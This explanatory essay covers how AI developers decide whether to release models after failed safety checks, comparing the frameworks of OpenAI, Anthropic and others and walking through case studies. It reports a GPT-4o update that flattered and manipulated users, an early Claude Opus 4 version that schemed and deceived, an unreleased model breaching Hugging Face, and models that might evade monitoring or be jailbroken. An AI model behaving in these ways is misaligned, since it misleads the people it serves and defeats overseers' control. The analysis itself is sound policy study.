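A developer with this limit might initially estimate a 0.05% chance that its new model has a certain danger, which is low enough for release. The model then fails a check that catches 64% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. A dangerous model is 12.8 times as likely to fail as a safe one (0.64 / 0.05), so the failure multiplies the odds of danger by 12.8 and raises the chance to about 0.6%, six times the limit. The developer should therefore stop the release because of this one failed check, even though the model is still more than 99% likely to be safe.

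Some failed checks should not stop a release. In this example, a failure raises the chance that a model is dangerous above the limit only if dangerous models are more than twice as likely to fail as safe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical set of attacks that succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. Failing that check would raise the odds that a model is dangerous by only 6%. The check hardly separates dangerous models from safe ones, even though the attacks' high success rate makes it look demanding.

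The starting chance matters as much as the check. If the starting chance were 1%, the developer would be above the limit before running any tests, and would have to pass three independent tests with the same error rates before it could release the model.

Estimating *B* and *L* is harder than using the formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to do this for hacking by estimating how much harm a model would add under different forms of release. For the most advanced models as of June 2026, it puts public access above the proposed limit on acceptable harm, even with strong safeguards. Only use inside the company is clearly below the limit. Access for trusted customers might also be acceptable if independent audits found the safeguards good enough. The paper's dollar figures are illustrative, and better estimates could change these conclusions.

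Some other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which do not define an acceptable level of risk.

### Offsetting within one danger and across dangers

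After the failed check, the developer could run another independent test for the same danger. If it has the same error rates, a dangerous model passes 36% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.36 / 0.95, or about 0.38.

| Results | Chance of this danger | Decision with a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0.05% | release |
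| One failure | 0.64% | stop |
| One failure, then one pass on the same danger | 0.24% | stop |
| One failure, then two passes on the same danger | 0.09% | release |
| One failure, then ten passes on unrelated dangers | 0.64% | stop |

When a check has few false alarms, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, so one pass doesn't cancel one failure, but two passes bring the chance that the model is dangerous below the limit. Passes on checks for unrelated dangers don't change that chance, because a dangerous model is as likely to get them as a safe one.

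Good results on other dangers reduce the total expected harm, but the total can't be lower than the harm expected from this danger alone. At a 0.64% chance, that harm is 0.0064 × 999*B*, or more than six times the benefit of release, so the developer should not release the model even if every other danger were impossible. To justify release, a defender of weighted scores would have to show that the benefit is larger, for example because the new model would replace an even more dangerous one.

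Adding up expected harm can also be stricter than using a separate gate for each danger. Suppose a model has three unrelated dangers, each with a 0.05% chance of causing a loss 999 times the benefit of release. Each chance is below the 0.1% limit, so the model passes all three gates. But the total expected harm is about 1.5 times the benefit, so the developer should stop the release.

When several tests check for the same danger, requiring a minimum number of passes can work much better than requiring all of them. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, considers a developer with 1,000 flawed versions of a model for every 10 good ones. The developer wants 99% of the versions it releases to be good. Each test passes 30% of the flawed versions and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the target and keeps nearly all the good versions.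 Requiring all 20 also meets the target but keeps only 36% of the good versions.

Pollanen assumes that all the tests measure the same requirement, and warns against using such a count to waive requirements that are each mandatory.

Correlation between the tests leaves a developer much less room to tolerate failures, because a flaw that gets past one test is likely to get past similar ones. At a correlation of 0.3, a developer that requires all 20 passes still misses the 99% target. A developer that requires every pass needs 8 tests to reach the target if the tests are independent, 74 at a correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 at 0.5. It keeps 66% of the good versions in the first case, 30% in the second, and about 10% in the third.

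Developers may not know how correlated their tests are. In another of Pollanen's examples, a developer runs 12 tests on 500 versions and releases only those that pass everything. The developer would release 0.4 flawed versions on average if the correlation were 0.2, as it assumes, but 4.3 if the correlation were really 0.4. Correlation also affects the table of failures and passes. If the two tests that the model passed always give the same result as each other, they count as one, and the chance of danger stays at 0.24%.

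A pass is also weak evidence of safety if the test is too small to detect a rare failure. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, with an acceptable one, which does so for 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test, lowers the odds that the model is the unsafe one by only 23%. To bring the chance that it is unsafe from 0.64% back to 0.1%, the developer would need a clean result on about 3,700 independent prompts. If both failure rates were ten times lower, the developer would need about 37,000.

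A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the failure being tested for is more common. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, a clean result on the same 520 prompts is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a single harmful answer is that it is unsafe. So whether later passes can offset a failure depends on how often an unsafe model would fail the later tests.

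### Testing again after a failure

A developer can easily get a pass by rerunning the same check on the same model. If an unsafe model has a 36% chance of passing each time, and the developer tests it up to three times and releases it as soon as it passes, the chance of release is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%.

The same three tests work much better if the developer decides beforehand to run all three and count every result. The table assumes that noise is independent between runs.

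| Rule | Unsafe models caught | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 64% | 5% |
| Up to three tests, release after any pass | 26% | 0.01% |
| Three tests, follow the majority | 70% | 0.7% |
| Three tests, average the results | 97% | 5% |

Following the majority of tests produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on a single test. Averaging the results keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and catches nearly every unsafe model, because it reduces noise and takes into account the size of each result. The sceptical test engineer has this kind of weighing in mind.

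If the runs have a correlation of 0.5, the unsafe model's chance of passing at least one of three falls from 74% to 61%. Averaging becomes less effective, catching 79% of unsafe models. Repeating the test adds nothing if every run has the same fault.

According to BioPharm International, some drug makers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the standard, then accepted the batch because of that result. People in the industry call this "testing into compliance", and it became a major issue after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) quotes the FDA's view that retesting without a proper investigation is unscientific.

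The FDA's current rules, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), require a manufacturer to investigate every result outside the standard, even if it has already rejected the batch, because the cause may affect other batches. The manufacturer can discard the result if there is clear evidence of a laboratory error. If the evidence is unclear, it has to carry out a full investigation. Similarly, if a model scores 0.40 on deception, an AI developer could look for a fault in the test before running it again.

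Switching to a different test after a failure causes a similar problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives an example from trials that check whether two drugs have equivalent effects in the body. Two statistical tests each have an error rate of about 5%. But in simulations of nine trial designs, with 400,000 simulated studies per design, using the second test whenever the first failed pushed the error rate above 5%. The error rate rises with the number of alternatives. The FDA calculates that if an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 22% chance of succeeding on at least one.

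A developer may also change the model after a failure and test the new version. This is reasonable if the change removes the danger, but otherwise each new version is another chance for an unsafe model to pass. Even if a strict test passes an unsafe version only 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions will pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) finds that a fixed threshold also fails to control the rate of wrong releases in systems that keep producing and checking new answers until one passes.

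To limit the total risk, the developer can make the test stricter for each new version. It could allow a 2.5% chance of passing an unsafe version the first time, 1.25% the second time, and half the previous chance each time after that. The total chance of releasing an unsafe version would then stay below 5%, however many versions the developer tried. But safe versions would also be less likely to pass each time, unless the developer collected more data for each test.

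## What the labs' written release rules say

A model that fails a check can justifiably be released on the basis of more evidence about the same danger, but not because of good results on unrelated dangers. The main AI developers' written policies mostly follow this rule. They let strong safeguards make up for a dangerous ability only if the safeguards address the same danger. Anthropic's current policy departs from this most clearly, because it ends in a judgement about all the risks and benefits together. OpenAI and Anthropic also consider how much risk their rivals are taking, which is unrelated to a model's own results.

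### OpenAI's first framework

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest rating in any category became the model's overall rating. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its overall rating was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or below.

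This was a conjunctive rule. If the ratings from low to critical count as 1 to 4, a model with three low ratings and one high rating averages 1.5, while a model with four medium ratings averages 2. A developer that went by the average would prefer the first model, but under this rule OpenAI could release only the second.

Within a category, though, safeguards could offset a dangerous ability, because OpenAI applied these limits to the model's ratings with safeguards in place. It got those ratings by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model. It later called this approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard directly. A model that refuses dangerous questions in an ordinary test may still answer them after a jailbreak, so a low score on the rerun can make the model look safer than it is.

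### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still using the framework's thresholds when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no part in its work, and kept High and Critical. It now tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

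OpenAI first decides how capable the model is. It runs automated tests on each model, with threshold scores set in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results. If the model scored below the thresholds, the group may conclude that it has not reached the "High" capability level. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. Its "holistic judgment" takes account of how sound the tests were, so one piece of evidence can offset another at this stage.

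OpenAI says it leans towards caution when the evidence is unclear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High on biology or hacking until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show that they do, the company lists the plausible ways the harm could happen and matches each with safeguards. For each way that involves misuse by people, it has to establish at least one of three claims: the model's refusals hold up against jailbreaks, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

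| Route to severe harm | Refusals hold up | Monitoring catches misuse | Only trusted users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice asks for help with a known pathogen | yes | no | no | covered |
| A criminal uses the model to attack companies | no | no | no | not covered |
| The same, if only vetted defenders get the hacking abilities | no | no | yes | covered |

A model must pass a gate for each route to harm, but it can do so in several ways. For example, good monitoring can make up for weak refusals on the same route. Strong refusals on biology don't stop the criminal in the second row, so OpenAI can't release this model to the public with its full hacking abilities. It could still release the model if only vetted defenders could use those abilities.

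Self-improvement is an exception. When a model reaches High in that category, OpenAI requires security controls to protect it from theft and tampering, but no further safeguards before deployment.

Although good results on one danger do not offset bad results on another, a bad result can make the rules for other dangers stricter. OpenAI warns that a model with High hacking ability that can also work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's protection against every other danger. If such a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked danger, OpenAI therefore requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. A weighted score with a fixed weight for each check cannot represent this rule, because a poor hacking result changes what the developer has to show for other dangers.

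OpenAI treats deception as one way a model might undermine its safeguards, not as a tracked danger of its own. If a model reaches High or Critical on a tracked danger, OpenAI requires the case for its safeguards to hold up against deception. In the example of five checks with a score of 0.40 on deception, OpenAI's framework alone would not stop the release if the model were below High on every tracked danger, though OpenAI could still hold it back for other reasons.

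### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI's strictest gate appears to be the one for models that reach Critical. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends on whether those requirements counted as a Critical standard. The rule does not specify who decides that or whether the standard must be public.

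OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, using the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", that the 2025 text applies to High models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

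The August announcement includes a training rule that is much closer to a veto. OpenAI's monitoring system raises a top-priority alert if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so an unresolved alert has the same effect as a confirmed one. This rule is easier for OpenAI to accept in training than at release, because pausing one run for a few hours disrupts far less than stopping a product, and staff can restart the run once they have checked.

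### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

No test result stops a release by itself under the second framework. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. It tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, may reject its recommendations and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

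The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it if necessary.

OpenAI's gate fails a model only if the people in charge conclude that the safeguards are insufficient, and those people want the product to succeed. A gate with a numerical threshold would fail a model regardless of what they want. But people can respond to a danger that no test covered, which a numerical gate cannot do.

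### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic used to have a rule much like OpenAI's. It committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems that hold sensitive positions, and AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. If all developers followed these recommendations, each threshold would work as a gate, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if other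 developers don't.

What it does commit to is publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The analysis has three steps:

1. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards.
2. It makes an overall assessment of risk.
3. It explains whether, and why, it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

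In the first step, a strong safety claim can offset a weaker one about the same danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misaligned AI. It argues that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that if one existed, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of such a misalignment were 1% and the safeguards had a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The remaining risk would be at most 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the safeguards would have to work 96% of the time to reach the same figure. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic can rule out a misalignment it has not observed.

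The other two steps don't follow this pattern. Anthropic gives no formula for the overall assessment, and doesn't rule out accepting a high risk from one threat because the others are low or the benefits are large. The policy could therefore be more lenient than a set of gates, but it could also be stricter, since three risks that are each just acceptable may be too large together. The outcome depends on how Anthropic measures the benefits, and the policy sets no scale for them and no limit on risk.

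Company experts draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or development goes ahead. Afterwards they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The reports follow a calendar, so many releases fall between them. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It can rely on an earlier analysis to release a model that is less capable or only slightly more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties still include approving relevant deployment decisions.

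Anthropic kept something close to a gate for one situation. A model is "highly capable" under the policy if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of progress. In that case, what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors:

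| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
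| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither of the first two rows applies when competitors have comparable models and weak safeguards, which may be when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic adds that it can still pause in any situation and would strongly consider doing so.

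It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other developers published rules in 2025 that also kept the dangers separate, though they stated the condition for release differently. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for each danger. It would make a model generally available only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate for every level the model had reached. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind let safeguards against a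 danger offset the model's capability in that area, and left the decision to people.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* sorted models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development. A model that only repeated what other tools already offered did not meet that condition, however dangerous the information was. If a model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk to moderate. One scenario was enough to trigger either response.

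xAI came closest to the numerical gates in the earlier examples. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set two limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check limits like these more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". But a clear limit is not necessarily a strict one, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

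| Policy | What stops a release | Can good results on other dangers make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A high or critical rating in any category, after safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Insufficient safeguards for a High or Critical danger | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer find the risks unjustified | Not ruled out |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An inadequate safety case for any critical level reached | No |
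| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk from any scenario | No |
| xAI, 2025 | A result over either limit | No |

The answers in the last column describe the rules' wording. The rules don't prevent an executive who is impressed by a model's other results from being more generous when judging whether its safeguards are "sufficient" or its safety case "adequate".

### When a rival takes more risk

A developer can argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little *marginal risk*, the extra risk caused by one more release, if people can already get a similar model elsewhere. This argument changes how good the safeguards must be to pass the gate, but it does not remove the gate or offset one danger with another.

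OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements for a particular danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical ability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

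The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Two developers that both followed it could not take turns undercutting each other's safety standards, because each would have to keep its own standards above the other's. Both could still lower their standards in response to a third developer without such a rule, as long as they stayed at least slightly above that developer's.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so readers of a release decision may find it hard to tell how much the case for release depends on the safeguards and how much on what competitors have already done.

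The capability thresholds are better protected against this reasoning. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in biology with the tools available in 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company can't avoid the High rating for its model just because a rival released an equally dangerous one last year. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" makes the comparison with rivals part of the threshold itself, so a rival's release could keep a model below it.

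Under Anthropic's procedure, if the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on an argument about marginal risk, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

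That does constrain the chief executive, but only if someone decides that the role was major. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and is also one of the two people whose decision would then need further approval. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

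The argument has a further weakness that neither policy fully resolves, which is that small increases in risk can add up. If one careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and each later release adds only 0.2 percentage points, each later developer can say that its own contribution is minor. But ten such releases would raise the chance to 5%, together adding as much risk as the first release did.

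### How binding the rules are

OpenAI announced the second version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A blog post from the same time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new structure but objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't say how certain it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

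The objection seems right about the published text. For each deployment, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be, but its framework does not give the required levels. The framework's long list of possible safeguards and tests is explicitly illustrative. Two careful people could read the same results, disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently minimised, and be unable to settle it using the framework.

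*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed outside assessment, found similar gaps across the industry. Published in December 2025, it scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would accept or to specify the capability level at which they would pause development. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite, so the scores do not describe its current policy. Anthropic's move from required safeguards to argued judgements would probably not raise its score on those two points, though its Risk Reports might raise it on others.

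Developers can also change their rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The leadership then decides, as it does for releases.

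Some of these changes came after a developer missed its own requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. In the new version, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

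Anthropic had good reasons for this. It had found that the short interval led to rushed testing, and no available method could measure the margin with confidence. A gate that depends on an unreliable measurement will cause false alarms, misses or both. Still, if a developer can loosen a requirement after failing to meet it, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next requirement.

Outside review could make up for some of this. Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, although the Trust can request one at any time. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements. But they can't stop a release, and they normally have 30 days after receiving the report to comment, so their verdict may come after the release decision.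 A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

### What the law requires of the decision

The European Union and California have both written these policies into law, mostly by requiring developers to have rules and follow them. Neither sets a general numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on the release decision go further than those in California's law. A signatory has to define criteria for accepting each major risk, usually as tiers of capability, and allow a safety margin. It may develop the model further or put it on the market only if it determines that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

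The Code combines a gate for each danger with a judgement about the total risk. It lets the developer set the limits and decide how to add up the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer chooses what result would stop a release. If it breaks the framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

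OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both sets of requirements, and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer text covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also has OpenAI's clearest release gate. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.

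OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable levels". It reviews the tiers for each kind of risk, but does not describe the separate step for judging overall risk that the EU Code requires. It has not yet set any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and argues that monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing before release. Even if that is true, OpenAI would learn about a failure only once people were using the model.

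The newer document also leaves out the rule that OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law, so the halt rule may be harder to enforce under that law. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, however.

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules can also give them a reason to write vague ones, because violations of vague rules are harder to prove. A regulator could easily show that a company had released a model with a dishonesty rate above 50%, but would have much more trouble showing that the company had not "sufficiently" minimised a risk, especially if the company had documented its reasons. Publishing the rules partly offsets this incentive, because customers, staff and critics can see how vague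 they are.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, along with outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says the steps Anthropic has already taken in this direction are voluntary and that it hopes to formalise them over time.

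## Releases that were stopped and releases that were not

The written rules leave most of the decision to people's judgement, so this section looks at what developers have done when their checks disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained at least one such decision, though some explanations are much more detailed than others.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

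The update's results on automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model, and some felt it was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

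OpenAI had gates at the time, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests of deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a launch. It judged the model's general behaviour by weighing the evidence, and had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good scores and happy users. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

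Making every existing test a gate would not have helped, because the model did well on those tests. Only the testers gave a warning, and the user trial was a poor reason to dismiss that warning, since people often like a model that agrees with them. In a hypothetical version of the decision, 5% of updates have a serious fault of this kind. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the others, and users like 90% of the faulty ones and 70% of the others. The testers' unease raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 14%. The users' approval then raises it to about 17%, so the good trial result should slightly increase concern.

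If the chance that an update is faulty is 17%, launching it makes sense only if a faulty update would do less than about five times as much harm as a good one would do good. A chatbot update might meet that condition because the developer can withdraw it within days, although a person who acts on bad advice in a crisis may not be able to undo what they did. But OpenAI could also have held the update briefly and tested it for sycophancy. A developer that can easily check a doubt doesn't have to either ignore it or cancel the release.

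Offsetting also seems to have helped cause the fault during training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

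For example, suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 0.4. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the answer loses 0.16 points, and training discourages flattery. With equal weights, the answer gains 0.05 points, and training encourages flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company assessed it separately, but those assessments were of little use in predicting the combined effect.

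By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' impressions and user trials looked good.

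This is a gate without a numerical threshold. OpenAI still weighs the evidence about whether a model behaves badly, but if it concludes that the model does, it is not supposed to release it, even if users like the model.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A month later, Anthropic could not rule out a more serious danger from its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's safety report.

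Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the threshold, but it concluded that it could no longer do so for this model and that more study was needed to settle the question. It treated the uncertain result as a failure, and good results on other dangers did not offset it.

Despite the failure, Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. It described its use of these safeguards as precautionary and provisional. They included filters that block help with these weapons and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the lower level of protection.

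A gate that leads to added safeguards can be much more sensitive than one that leads to cancellation, because its false alarms do less harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss 999 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Suppose also that safeguards prevent 80% of that loss but reduce the benefit by 2% because they block some harmless requests.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best decision |
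|---|---|
| Below 0.0025% | release without the safeguards |
| 0.0025% to 0.49% | release with the safeguards |
| Above 0.49% | stop the release |

If safeguards were not available, the developer would have to stop the release at a chance of 0.1%. With safeguards, the developer should start adding protection at about 0.0025% and can keep releasing models up to almost 0.5%. This upper limit depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, and it falls to about 0.16% if they prevent only 40% of the loss.

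Critics later disputed whether the danger was real. The absence of an attack can't settle the question, because the safeguards may have prevented one.

An early version of Claude Opus 4 also failed a check on deception. Apollo Research, the outside group that later tested GPT-6 Astra, found that this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and judged, largely from its own tests, that the problem was mostly gone from the released version. The case for release would have been stronger if Apollo had repeated its tests on the final version.

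### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It did not release the model to the public.

Anthropic wrote in its safety report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. A developer can therefore restrict a model even when it has failed no formal gate. This is useful when the written rules omit a danger, but outsiders cannot count on it, because the policy does not require the developer to do the same next time.

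The report also described the model as Anthropic's best-aligned so far, and as probably its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage when it does, rarely, misbehave, and people tend to trust it with harder work. If one model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and a second in 1 in 2,000, but each of the second model's failures does five times as much harm, the second is more dangerous. A score that adds up rates of misbehaviour would still rate it as safer.

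### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had already delayed one model in 2026. Its slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in August may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen the model's alignment training.

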